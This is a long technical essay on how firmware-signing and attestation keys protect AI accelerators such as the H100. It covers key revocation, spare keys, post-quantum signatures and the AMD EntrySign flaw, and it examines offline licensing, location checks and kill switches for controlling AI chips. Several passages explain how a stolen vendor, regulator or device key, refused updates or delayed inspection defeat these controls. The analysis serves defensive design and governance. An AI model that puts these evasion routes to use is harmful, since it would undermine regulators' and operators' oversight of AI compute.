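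The scheduler also has information that individual customers lack. It can compare the number of GPUs with the operator's purchase records and detect "H100s" that run too slowly. In large systems, it could check the switches as well as the GPUs. But Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* says the certificates for each component of a GB200 NVL switch system also lead to an Nvidia CA. If that CA and the GPUs' CA share a root, theft of the root key would undermine both checks.

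The customer's decision to release the decryption key matters most because it can't be reversed. Nvidia can revoke a certificate a day later, but the thief will still have the model. In the table, "detectable" therefore means that someone could notice the forgery before then.

| Stolen key | GPU start-up | Server | Cluster scheduler | Customer's release of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver signing, as in 2022 | Still sound | Lost if the operating system accepts the key | Detectable if it checks the server's software | Still sound; the CPU's report covers the customer's virtual machine |
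| Firmware signing | Lost | Detectable if it checks GPU measurements | Detectable if it checks GPU measurements | Detectable, unless altered firmware can use the identity key |
| Manifest signing | Still sound | Lost for old, flawed firmware | Lost for old, flawed firmware | Lost for old, flawed firmware |
| Firmware and manifest signing | Lost | Lost | Detectable if it compares GPUs with each other | Lost, unless the customer has kept earlier manifests |
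| Intermediate identity CA | Still sound on real GPUs | Detectable by physical inspection | Detectable with an inventory | Detectable with a list of chips; otherwise lost until revocation |
| Identity root | Still sound on real GPUs | Detectable by physical inspection | Detectable with an inventory | Detectable with a list of chips; otherwise lost until the verifier gets a new root |

### Does one stolen key undo everything?

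Some designs do depend on a single root. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) proposes a way for two people to sign documents with their phones, and says that trust in the signing keys "rests entirely" on the manufacturer's attestation root. Trust in a GPU depends on more than that root. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, considers a manufacturer that colludes with a spy agency to issue false attestations. The two could add a fake machine to a network, but couldn't necessarily decrypt what a real one was already running. In the hypothetical cloud, a thief with the identity root likewise couldn't use it to change the firmware on the 10,000 real GPUs.

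However, a customer who is about to release a secret has less protection than the separate keys suggest. Without a list of chips or other records, a thief who has altered firmware or a counterfeit GPU ready can deceive the customer if they have

(identity CA key) or (firmware key and manifest key)

Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and that the thefts are independent. The chance of losing both the firmware and manifest keys is then 0.01%, but the chance that the thief can deceive the customer is still about 1%, because the identity key alone is enough. Adding a list of manufactured chips, protected by a fourth key, means the thief needs either the firmware and manifest keys or the identity and list keys, which lowers the chance to about 0.02%. If the vendor kept all four keys in one place and a thief took them together, the chance would return to 1%.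 Separate storage and a list therefore do little for the customer unless the vendor uses both.

Storing the keys separately is also not enough if one key can replace another. The verifier's copies of the device and manifest roots come with its software, so anyone able to publish a false update to that software could replace both. A programming mistake could also let one key work in place of another, as when Microsoft's mail servers accepted a consumer key for business accounts. If a verifier accepted the device root for manifests, a thief who stole only that root's key could forge manifests too. The H100's external root-of-trust chip and its boot ROM both check the FSP's firmware, but a thief would have to steal two keys only if the checks use different ones.

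Google has published the most about how it keeps its keys apart, although its account covers Titan and not the GPUs it buys from Nvidia. It keeps the key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline hardware security module, which several people must cooperate to use. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* adds that Google uses Caliptra to measure what runs in each chip package and Titan to help authorise and revoke code. It is not clear whether the same people control Titan's firmware key and the keys that protect the list of chips.

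AMD keeps its root identity key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign an intermediate key for each processor family, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. The intermediate key signs the certificates of individual chips. This arrangement limits how often AMD needs the root key, but doesn't show who can use AMD's firmware-signing keys.

Nvidia has separate roots for devices and manifests, and it lets customers add their own certificates to ConnectX-9 cards. Nvidia doesn't state in its public documentation where it keeps the firmware-signing and manifest-signing keys for its GPUs, or whether the same employees can use both.

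## How hardware can survive the loss of a signing key

A chip can survive the theft of a firmware-signing key if its maker gave it spare keys before selling it. MSI's computers could not recover because Boot Guard has a single fused key. Some newer designs accept several keys, each with its own fuse to cancel it, so the vendor can retire a stolen key and sign with another. Nvidia says the H100 supports key revocation, but public descriptions don't show how many spare keys it has. Spare keys don't help if someone breaks the signature algorithm they all use. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

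### Spare keys, revocation bits and rollback counters

Burning a fuse in the chip can cancel a key permanently, because nobody can reset a burned fuse. The manufacturer leaves one fuse unburned for each key, and the chip stops accepting a key once its fuse is burned.

Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, works this way. Under the Open Compute Project's specification, the vendor creates up to four key pairs for the ECDSA signature scheme before it makes the chip. It lists the hashes of the public keys and burns a hash of the whole list into fuses. Leaving out the post-quantum keys, which the list also covers:

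fused value = hash(hash(K₀), hash(K₁), hash(K₂), hash(K₃))

The list of keys comes with the firmware, and the chip's fuses store a hash of it. The hash takes 384 bits however long the list is, and each key needs one more fuse for its revocation bit. The vendor can't add a key after manufacture, because that would change the hash.

Fuses also store the rollback counter, *c*. Suppose firmware *f* has version number *v* and a signature σ that matches public key Kᵢ. The chip starts *f* only if

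Kᵢ is on the list, its revocation bit is 0, Verify(Kᵢ, hash(*f*), σ) = yes, and *v* ≥ *c*

The counter blocks old firmware that has a valid signature but a known flaw. Caliptra's counters must allow at least 64 steps, and under the specification vendors are expected to use them sparingly. A vendor that raised the counter every month could use up 64 steps in just over five years. Raising it also prevents an operator from going back to the previous version if the new one is faulty.

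A rollback counter doesn't stop someone who has the signing key, because they can give malicious firmware any version number. Setting the key's revocation bit does stop them, but it also blocks everything the vendor signed with that key, so the vendor must use another key to re-sign any firmware it still needs.

### What Nvidia has disclosed about the H100

One version of Nvidia's H100 has an external root-of-trust chip on its board, called the CEC. According to Nvidia's product brief, quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), the CEC provides "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" and checks the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU may start from it.

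The GSP, the GPU's control processor, normally gets its firmware from the driver package, and the FSP inside the GPU checks it. Revoking a key in the external chip would not necessarily affect that check. Nvidia could retire a stolen GSP key if the FSP's replaceable firmware determines which keys are valid. If boot ROM or fuses determine this instead, Nvidia would also need revocation bits inside the GPU. Public descriptions don't establish which design Nvidia uses.

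### One theft with four keys

Suppose a vendor sells an AI chip with four keys, K₀ to K₃. It signs all its firmware with the private key for K₀ and keeps the other three private keys offline, in separate places. The current firmware is version 5. A thief copies the private key for K₀, and the vendor finds out.

1. The vendor stops signing with K₀ and checks that the other keys are safe.
2. It signs version 6 with K₁. Every chip already accepts K₁, because its hash was on the list from the start.
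3. Operators install version 6, replace any backup copy of the old firmware, and restart their chips.
4. They confirm that each chip has started from firmware signed with K₁.
5. Each chip burns the revocation bit for K₀.

As with Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates, the replacement has to be installed before the old key is revoked. A chip that revoked K₀ while it had only version 5 installed would not start.

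| Event | Revocation bits for K₀ to K₃ | Vendor signs with | Would the thief's firmware start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies K₀ | 0000 | K₀ | Yes |
| Operator installs version 6 | 0000 | K₁ | Yes |
| Chip revokes K₀ | 1000 | K₁ | No |
| Thief copies K₁; chip revokes it | 1100 | K₂ | No |
| Thief copies K₂; chip revokes it | 1110 | K₃ | No |
| Thief copies K₃ | 1110 | K₃ | Yes, for the life of the chip |

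A chip with *n* keys can survive *n* − 1 thefts if the thief takes them one at a time. Real designs may have fewer spares than their number of slots suggests. OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, has four slots for ordinary keys and four for post-quantum ones. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* reserves the first slot for testing and repair, leaving three production keys, enough to survive two thefts. Routine rotation also uses these slots. A vendor that retired one of four keys every two years would have no spare left after six years, even without a theft.

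The switch also interrupts work. Caliptra can normally update its firmware while the rest of the chip keeps running, but an update that uses a different vendor key requires a cold boot. In the hypothetical cloud with 10,000 GPUs, the operator would have to schedule restarts on all 1,250 servers.

Customers can protect themselves before the restarts are complete if the chip supports attestation. Before the firmware runs, Caliptra's boot ROM records the number of the vendor key that signed it. A customer could refuse any chip whose report showed K₀, including one running the thief's firmware. But the recorded values don't include the revocation bits, so a report showing K₁ doesn't prove that the chip would reject K₀ the next time it starts.

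### If the thief acts first

As with MSI's update-signing keys, the thief may install firmware on a chip before the vendor does, and that firmware could then block the vendor's update. It might also burn the revocation bits for K₁, K₂ and K₃, leaving the stolen key as the only valid one.

The chip therefore needs to limit who can burn fuses. Caliptra's specification requires chip makers to authorise these changes but leaves the method to them. One option is to require a command signed with an offline key, which someone who stole K₀ would not have. OpenTitan's early boot code has to lock access to the fuses before the owner's firmware runs. This stops malicious owner firmware from burning fuses, but the chip maker signs the early boot code, so a thief with the maker's key could replace it with a version that leaves the fuses unlocked.

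The hardware must also prevent the thief's firmware from blocking the next update. In one of Caliptra's modes, the boot ROM fetches firmware at every start from another component, such as the server's management controller. An honest operator can then restart an infected chip with the vendor's firmware, as long as the thief hasn't revoked the vendor's keys. But a dishonest operator can load the thief's firmware the same way, or decline the update that revokes K₀.

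SP 800-193, guidance from the US standards agency NIST on making firmware resilient, has three principles: protection, detection and recovery. The Open Compute Project summarises them as authenticating updates, noticing corrupted firmware and restoring good firmware. A stolen signing key undermines protection and can undermine detection, because the thief can give malicious firmware a valid signature. The chip can still recover if it has a good copy of its firmware signed with a key that is neither stolen nor revoked.

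Hardware can survive the loss of a signing key if the vendor has an offline recovery key. The vendor keeps this key in a vault and signs nothing with it until an emergency, so someone who breaks into the company's network and copies the keys in daily use cannot reach it. The vendor has to create the recovery key before manufacture and test it occasionally, or it might discover during an emergency that the key is lost. Fetching the key and assembling the people who can use it also takes time, which gives the thief longer to use the stolen key.

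### Keys that an owner can replace

OpenTitan lets the owner of a chip replace their keys without using up fuses. The chip maker signs the early boot code, and the owner signs the code that runs after it. The owner's public keys are in flash memory, which the early boot code protects. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes how they change:

1. The current owner erases their secrets from the chip and signs a command to unlock it.
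2. The new owner creates new keys, and the current owner signs the public ones.
3. The chip checks that signature and stores the new keys beside the old ones.
4. The chip restarts with the new owner's firmware. If the signature passes, the chip disables the old keys and locks itself to the new owner.

An owner whose code-signing key had leaked could presumably transfer the chip to themselves with new keys, using the same procedure as for a transfer to a new owner. If the new keys don't work, the old ones are still there. Someone who stole only the code-signing key could not approve a transfer, because the owner has separate keys for signing code, unlocking the chip and approving the next owner. Each unlock command includes a number specific to the chip, so an owner with 10,000 chips would need to sign 10,000 commands.

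The maker can approve a new owner but can't unlock a chip that an owner has locked. But that limit depends on the early boot code, and someone who stole the maker's firmware key could sign a version of the code without the limit.

### Making theft harder or easier to notice

Spare keys limit the damage after a theft. Vendors can also make the theft less likely, or at least more visible.

An intruder who controls the computer that sends files to a hardware security module can't copy the signing key out of the module, but can use the module to sign malicious firmware. The vendor can stop further signing by cutting off the intruder's access, but signatures the intruder already has will stay valid until the chips revoke the key.

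With *k*-of-*n* signing, *k* out of *n* keyholders must cooperate. The chip can check several signatures, or the keyholders can each hold a share of one key and produce an ordinary signature together. The second method works with chips already in use. Suppose that any two of three shares are enough, and each has an independent 1% chance of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

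A vendor that splits its signing key into shares can lose one share and still sign. Splitting the key protects less if the shares are in the same building or on the same model of security module, because one break-in or flaw could expose several. Signers may also approve a malicious file because they can't tell what is in it. Petrie points out that an employee could put a backdoor in the firmware, which would then get a genuine signature. To catch that, the signers would need to review the source code and build the firmware themselves, even in an emergency when the vendor needs the update quickly.

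Caliptra lets a chip's owner require a second signature on firmware. Once the owner has burned the hash of their own public key into the chip, it accepts only firmware with valid signatures from both the vendor and the owner. A thief who has only the vendor's key then can't run firmware on a cloud company's chips. But the owner has to protect another key and sign every update, and losing that key could leave the chips unable to take new firmware. The scheme also doesn't protect a cloud company's customers from the company itself, because a dishonest company would supply the second signature.

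A transparency log is a public list of signed firmware. The vendor can add entries, but nobody can remove them without being detected. A verifier accepts firmware only if it comes with proof that its hash is in the log, so a thief who signs malicious firmware with a stolen key must publish its hash or the verifier will reject it. Logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, which keeps the proofs short. For a million entries, a proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

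The Trusted Computing Group notes that a log stops an operator from hiding a malicious build but doesn't guarantee that anybody inspected the build. For closed firmware such as Nvidia's, outsiders would see only a hash or an unreadable file. But Nvidia could notice an entry it hadn't made, so the log would be most useful for detecting a theft if the vendor watched it closely. The log also needs its own signing key, and a thief with both keys could show one customer a false version.

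### AMD's microcode flaw

AMD's processors accepted forged microcode because of a flaw called EntrySign, even though nobody had stolen AMD's key. Google researchers found the flaw, and AMD and Google disclosed it in early 2025. It affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026).

Signatures are safe only if nobody can in practice find a second file with the same hash. AMD used a function called CMAC to compute its hashes, as a post on Openwall (2025), a security mailing list, explains. CMAC is meant for people who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key *k* can construct a different message *m*′ that gives the same result as *m*:

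CMAC(*k*, *m*′) = CMAC(*k*, *m*)

AMD's key was an example key from a public NIST document, and the company had used it since Zen 1, according to TechSpot. Researchers could therefore make microcode that passed the check. Heise's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* describes a demonstration that makes the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. An attacker needs administrator rights, but AMD's SEV memory encryption is supposed to protect cloud customers even from an administrator.

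Switching to another signing key would not have helped, because the processor would have checked it with the same weak function. AMD had to change the check, which it did with a microcode update. Processors lose such updates when they power off, and they start again with their built-in code, so the fix has to load before an attacker can load anything else. This is probably why Ubuntu says a complete fix needs new motherboard firmware and can't come from the operating system alone.

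That made the repair slow, because board makers had to adapt and test the fix for each model. In April 2025, weeks after AMD sent them the Zen 5 fix, only MSI had released it, and only for some boards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*. The process also revealed the flaw early. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that an Asus update page mentioned it in January, before AMD had announced anything.

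### Calculating a private key

An attacker may also be able to calculate a private key from the public one. An RSA public key contains a large number *N* = *p* × *q*, and anyone who factors *N* into the primes *p* and *q* can compute the private key. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, used a desktop computer to factor a root key of only 512 bits, which belonged to a certificate authority that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999.

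The public factoring record is now much higher, at 896 bits. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the challenge number RSA-896 and published the two primes in *RSA-896*. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running throughout.

Chips use larger keys or different algorithms:

| Design | Whose signature | Ordinary algorithm | Post-quantum algorithm |
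|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | RSA | None in the published boot sequence |
| Caliptra 2.1 | Vendor and owner | ECDSA, 384-bit curve | LMS or ML-DSA-87 |
| OpenTitan | Chip maker | ECDSA, 256-bit curve | SLH-DSA |
| OpenTitan | Owner | RSA, 3,072 bits | None in the ownership-transfer documentation |

RSA keys in current use generally have at least 2,048 bits, and the H100's probably does too. The work that the best published factoring method needs grows approximately as

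exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 35 billion times as much work to factor as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) also concludes that ordinary computers still can't feasibly factor keys of this size. Factoring doesn't help an attacker forge ECDSA signatures, which depend on a different mathematical problem.

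Breaking a 1,024-bit key would take only about 30 times as much work as breaking RSA-896. Attackers can also forge a signature without finding the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a method that is practical at 1,024 bits and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reports that in November, the agents further reduced the work needed for 1,024-bit forgeries, though 2,048-bit keys remained secure. Any old device that still checks firmware with a 1,024-bit key is therefore at risk even if its maker has guarded the key perfectly.

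These estimates assume that attackers use published methods. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him and British officials who saw "no immediate threat".

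Prince's advice, if right, applies to every ordinary algorithm in the table. It is not yet public whether the weaknesses make forgery practical at the sizes chips use or only reduce the margin of safety. The joint statement also says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

### Post-quantum firmware signatures

If an attacker could forge RSA signatures, a chip with four RSA keys would be no safer than a chip with one. The vendor would have to change the algorithm, but the first check is in boot ROM, which nobody can update. New firmware could add a post-quantum check to later stages, but an attacker who could forge the first stage's signature could remove that check.

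The US National Security Agency had asked for firmware signatures using LMS by 2025 under CNSA 2.0, its set of algorithms for national-security systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the agency called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and for systems that can change algorithms easily, ahead of a CNSA 2.0 deadline on 1 January. A chip can change the algorithm it uses for its first check only if its designers put more than one in the ROM.

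The security of LMS depends only on a hash function, so it is comparatively well understood. However, each LMS signature uses up a one-time key. In Caliptra, one LMS key pair can make 32,768 signatures, and a chip can accept 32 such key pairs from the vendor, for about a million signatures in total. If the vendor restores a signing machine from a backup and reuses a one-time key, an attacker may be able to forge signatures. The specification recommends creating the key pairs in several security modules in different places, which also means that separate sites don't have to share a count of used one-time keys.

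Unlike LMS, ML-DSA doesn't require the vendor to keep count of its signatures, but the signatures are larger. In Caliptra's format, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 1,620 for LMS and 96 for ECDSA. ML-DSA also relies on newer, lattice-based mathematics. OpenTitan uses SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions, as LMS is, but doesn't require a count.

New schemes can fail too. In July 2026, researchers using Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). No production system was affected. Caliptra and OpenTitan reduce this risk by combining two algorithms:

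accept only if the ordinary signature and the post-quantum signature are both valid

If a chip requires two signatures on its firmware, each made with a different algorithm, an attacker would have to break or steal both signing keys. In Caliptra 1.1, a fuse determined whether the chip checked an LMS signature as well as the ECDSA one. The CHIPS Alliance's specification for Caliptra 2.1 requires the boot ROM to check two signatures every time. The ROM also gives each chip an ML-DSA identity key for attestation alongside its ECDSA one.

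Caliptra's specification lists Google and Microsoft as committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. It doesn't identify which of these chips are AI accelerators, although Google and Microsoft both design some. Nvidia contributed to the specification but isn't listed as a committed user. The commitments are to Caliptra in general, not to a particular version, so they don't show how many of these companies' chips already check post-quantum signatures.

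## Chip licences and location checks after a key theft

A vendor with spare keys can retire a stolen one, but only on chips whose operators install the new firmware. A government that wants to control AI chips can't count on operators to do this, because they may be the people it wants to control. Some proposals would require a regulator's permission for a chip to keep working, and others would require the chip to prove its location. Both depend on signing keys. In one detailed design for chip licences, the regulator's control lasts only as long as the vendor's firmware-signing key stays secret.

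### How an offline licence works

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but a smuggled chip works as well as any other. Offline licensing is meant to make a chip stop working unless its owner keeps getting permission to use it. Petrie took the general idea from other researchers and in 2024 designed a version that a vendor could deliver as a firmware update, perhaps within a year.

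The permission is a licence, a small file that the regulator signs. It names one chip, has a number of its own and allows a fixed count of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence's number, so that nobody can use that licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
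4. While it runs, it subtracts clock cycles from the meter. At zero it halts and goes back to the first step.

If *R* is the regulator's public key, the chip accepts a licence ℓ with signature σ only if

ℓ names this chip, the number of ℓ > the last number used, and Verify(*R*, hash(ℓ), σ) = yes

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 × 10⁹ cycles a second, it lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

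A chip in constant use would need about 54 licences a year, and an operator with 10,000 chips would need more than half a million. Software could handle most of the work. The chip doesn't need a network connection, since the owner can email the regulator a list of chip identifiers and load the licences it sends back. The chip also doesn't need to know the date, which an owner could falsify.

Making the chip remember which licences it has used is harder. An owner who could restore the chip's memory to an earlier state could keep reusing one licence indefinitely. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses, as chips already do for rollback counters, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. With 100 bits and one licence per bit, the example licences would run out after 681 days. For 100 licences to last five years, each would have to cover about 18 days, so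 a chip could run for up to 18 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Restarts also use up fuses, because the chip loses the rest of its current allowance when it powers off.

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes another method, in which the chip creates a random number at each start and waits for the regulator to sign it. This prevents reuse of old signatures, but a data centre would need an answer from the regulator every time it restarted a machine.

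### What each stolen key would give a thief

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Chips affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's licence-signing key | Sign licences for any chip | All chips with the matching public key | New firmware with a new regulator key, on every chip |
| One chip's device key | Sign false reports about that chip | One | The regulator stops licensing that chip |
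| Vendor's firmware-signing key | Run firmware that has no licence check | All chips that accept the key | Revocation of the vendor's key in every chip |

With the regulator's key, a thief could sell licences to anyone with smuggled chips. The thief could also make honest owners' chips reject every genuine licence. A chip accepts only licence numbers higher than the last one it used, so once it accepted a forged licence with the highest possible number, no genuine licence could have a higher one.

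An owner who extracted a chip's device key could use it mainly to hide a stockpile of licences. Owners could save licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them, and ten saved licences would keep a chip running for another 68 days. To prevent this, Petrie would require proof, through attestation, that the chip has used its earlier licences before it gets more, but an owner with the device key could forge that proof. The key wouldn't help the owner run the chip without licences, because the chip checks them with the regulator's public key and not its own.

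The vendor's key is the most powerful of the three, and the regulator has no say in how the vendor protects it.

### Why the vendor's key overrides the regulator's

The regulator's public key *R* is part of the firmware, and only the vendor's signature protects it from changes. The chip starts any firmware with a valid vendor signature and then uses whichever regulator key it contains. Someone with the vendor's private key needs nothing from the regulator to sign a version that replaces *R* with their own public key, or one that skips the licence check.

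Petrie considers having several regulators sign each licence, for example two out of three, in case one of them loses its key. But the rule that a licence needs two signatures is also in the firmware, so a thief with the vendor's key can remove it along with everything else. Suppose each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen:

| Design | Keys that defeat it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator signs licences | The regulator's or the vendor's | 1.99% |
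| Two of three regulators sign licences | Two regulators' or the vendor's | 1.03% |
| Two of three regulators sign licences and also the firmware | Two regulators' | 0.03% |

Adding more regulators to the second design could never bring the figure below 1%, the chance of losing the vendor's key.

The third design is not Petrie's, but the hardware for something like it exists. Caliptra lets a chip's owner require a second signature on firmware, and regulators could provide that signature instead. The chip would have to keep the regulators' public keys outside the firmware, in fuses or boot ROM, so the vendor probably couldn't add this to chips it had already sold. Regulators would also have to approve every update, including urgent security fixes, and their signatures would provide little assurance unless the vendor showed them its source code.

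Petrie says the vendor must keep its key secure too. The design had to work on existing chips within a year, which left few places for a regulator's key other than firmware that the vendor signs.

### When the owner doesn't want the repair

After most key thefts, the owners of the affected machines want them fixed. MSI's customers had good reason to install new firmware, and the State Department was glad to have Microsoft's stolen key disabled. But an owner of smuggled chips benefits from a stolen licensing key, so they won't install an update that revokes it, and they can keep the chips offline to stop anyone else from installing it.

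How well the usual safeguards work depends on which key such an owner has.

| Safeguard | No stolen key | Regulator's key | Vendor's firmware-signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | The chip stops when its licences run out | The owner signs new ones | The altered firmware ignores licences |
| Rollback counter | Blocks old firmware, once somebody has raised the counter | Blocks old firmware, but the current version accepts forged licences | The owner can choose any version number |
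| Attestation | Shows whether the owner has updated | Can show that the chip has used forged licences, if the owner sends a report | Can show altered firmware, if the owner sends a report |
| Inspection | Can find missing chips and signs of tampering | Can also compare a chip's use with the licences issued to it | The best remaining check, but only where inspectors can go |

Expiring licences are the best way to deal with an owner who refuses to update. The regulator can require the new firmware before issuing the next licence, so within about a week the chip is either updated or stops working, unless the owner has stockpiled licences. Microsoft could not apply this pressure when it replaced its Secure Boot certificates, because computers that missed the update kept working.

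An owner with the regulator's private key can ignore this pressure indefinitely. The design could add a limit on the licence numbers that each firmware version accepts. If the limit were 54 above the chip's current number, and the firmware also capped the allowance in each licence, a stolen key would keep the chip running for about a year at most. Honest owners would have to update their firmware at least once a year.

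Old firmware without the licence check has a valid signature, so a chip can run without a licence until somebody installs the new version and raises the rollback counter. For new chips, the vendor can do this in the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law or, failing that, making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in later export applications. These measures would have little effect on buyers of smuggled chips.

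Refusing updates can also let an owner exploit a flaw in a later version. Suppose a chip has version 5, the vendor releases version 8 with a flaw in the licence check, and version 9 corrects it. An owner still on version 5 can install version 8 at any time and exploit the flaw for the life of the chip, while an owner who updated promptly to version 9 and raised the counter can't go back to version 8.

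If a chip's attestation report included the number of the last licence used, it could expose a stolen regulator key, because the regulator could look for numbers higher than any it had issued. Attestation could also expose a stolen vendor key, since altered firmware on an H100 should produce a different attestation key. But the owner has to send the report. Owners who need more licences or permission to buy more chips have a reason to cooperate, whereas an owner with the vendor's key needs no more licences. If the regulator has sales records, it will at least notice that some chips have stopped reporting.

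The remaining option is inspection, and Petrie suggests unannounced visits to confirm that chips are where they should be and show no signs of tampering. If an operator had altered 50 of its 10,000 chips and inspectors examined 500 at random, they would have about a 92% chance of including at least one altered chip. They would still have to recognise it, and altered firmware leaves no physical marks. The H100 normally gets its main firmware from the driver each time it starts, so an owner with a few minutes' warning could restart the chips with the genuine version. A government that is hiding its chips also won't let inspectors in.

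### Location checks

A location check asks less of a chip than a licence does. The chip can go on working anywhere, but it has to answer messages in a way that shows roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures the time *t* until the answer arrives. Signals in optical fibre travel at about *v* = 200,000 kilometres a second, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

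*d* ≤ *vt* / 2

An answer that takes one millisecond must come from a chip within 100 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer. Network and chip delays make the location estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

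The timing check detects a trick that worked in the TEE.fail demonstration, where researchers passed off a report from another computer's GPU as their own. If a machine near the server forwards the random number to a chip 3,000 kilometres away, the answer takes at least 30 milliseconds longer.

An extracted device key defeats the location check. The chip's owner can put the key in an ordinary computer near the server, and that computer will answer correctly and on time while the chip runs in another country. The check locates the key, and the regulator has to assume the chip is with it. A device key therefore matters far more for location checks than for licences.

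Someone who wanted to smuggle 1,000 chips this way would have to extract 1,000 keys. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel processors with cheap equipment, but not from an Nvidia GPU. A thief with the vendor's device-identity CA key wouldn't need to extract any, because they could certify a counterfeit identity for each missing chip. This would fail if the server checked public keys against a list of manufactured chips' keys.

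### Off-switches in the silicon, and FlexHEG

An embedded off-switch would put the licence check into the chip's circuits, where new firmware couldn't remove it. Petrie expected a hardware version to reach new chips in two to four years. The vendor's key could no longer be used to override the regulator's key, but the regulator's public key would be as permanent as the Boot Guard hash in MSI's computers. A thief who got the matching private key could license those chips for as long as they lasted, so two-of-three signing and spare keys would help much more in this design than in the firmware version.

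An off-switch could instead let the chip run until it receives a signed order to stop. A hostile owner can keep the chip offline so that the order never arrives. A thief who steals the key that signs stop orders can also shut down other people's chips, whereas a stolen licence-signing key mainly lets the thief keep chips running.

Some proposals, such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would move the check from the chip to a separate device beside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which states jointly vet devices that intercept the data passing between AI chips and compare it with what the operator has declared. Such devices could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip. The devices would have firmware and would presumably sign their findings, so they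 would need the same kinds of key as a GPU, and anyone who could sign their firmware could change what they report.

Between rival states, a vendor's control of its signing key is a problem even if nobody steals the key. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit AI training and relied on Nvidia's chips to report what the chips had run. Nvidia could sign new firmware at the US government's request. For China, that possibility would be about as bad as a stolen key. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into chips, and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips.

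Their list of research needs includes open, heavily vetted hardware designs for secure boot and a way to scan a finished chip to confirm that its layout matches the published design. This would help against a back door in the silicon, but a secure-boot circuit without a back door still starts any code the keyholder signs. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This rule would limit the designer's power only if it also applied to firmware updates, since an update can change what the chip enforces.

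Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification so that states don't depend on chips alone: features in the chips, network devices, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A stolen GPU key would damage the first layer most. A power meter would still show if a data centre was using far more electricity than its declared work required. But the researchers expect that states could get around all the technical layers, including the meters and network devices, until much more research is done. They say the layers that rely on people could start soonest.

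### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has argued against building any remote off-switch into its chips. A Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its GPUs, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded shortly afterwards in an August 2025 blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

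Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers so that no one weakness can bring down a system. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a key-escrow scheme that gave the government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Nvidia says the government's back door undermined users' confidence. The post also distinguishes a hard-wired switch from features that the user controls, such as "find my phone". It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

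Under offline licensing, every licensed chip would depend on one regulator, or a few. If an intruder destroyed the regulator's signing key or kept the regulator from answering licence requests, chips in compliant data centres would begin to stop working within days. Owners could protect themselves by saving licences, but a hostile owner could also use saved licences to keep running chips after the regulator stopped issuing new ones.

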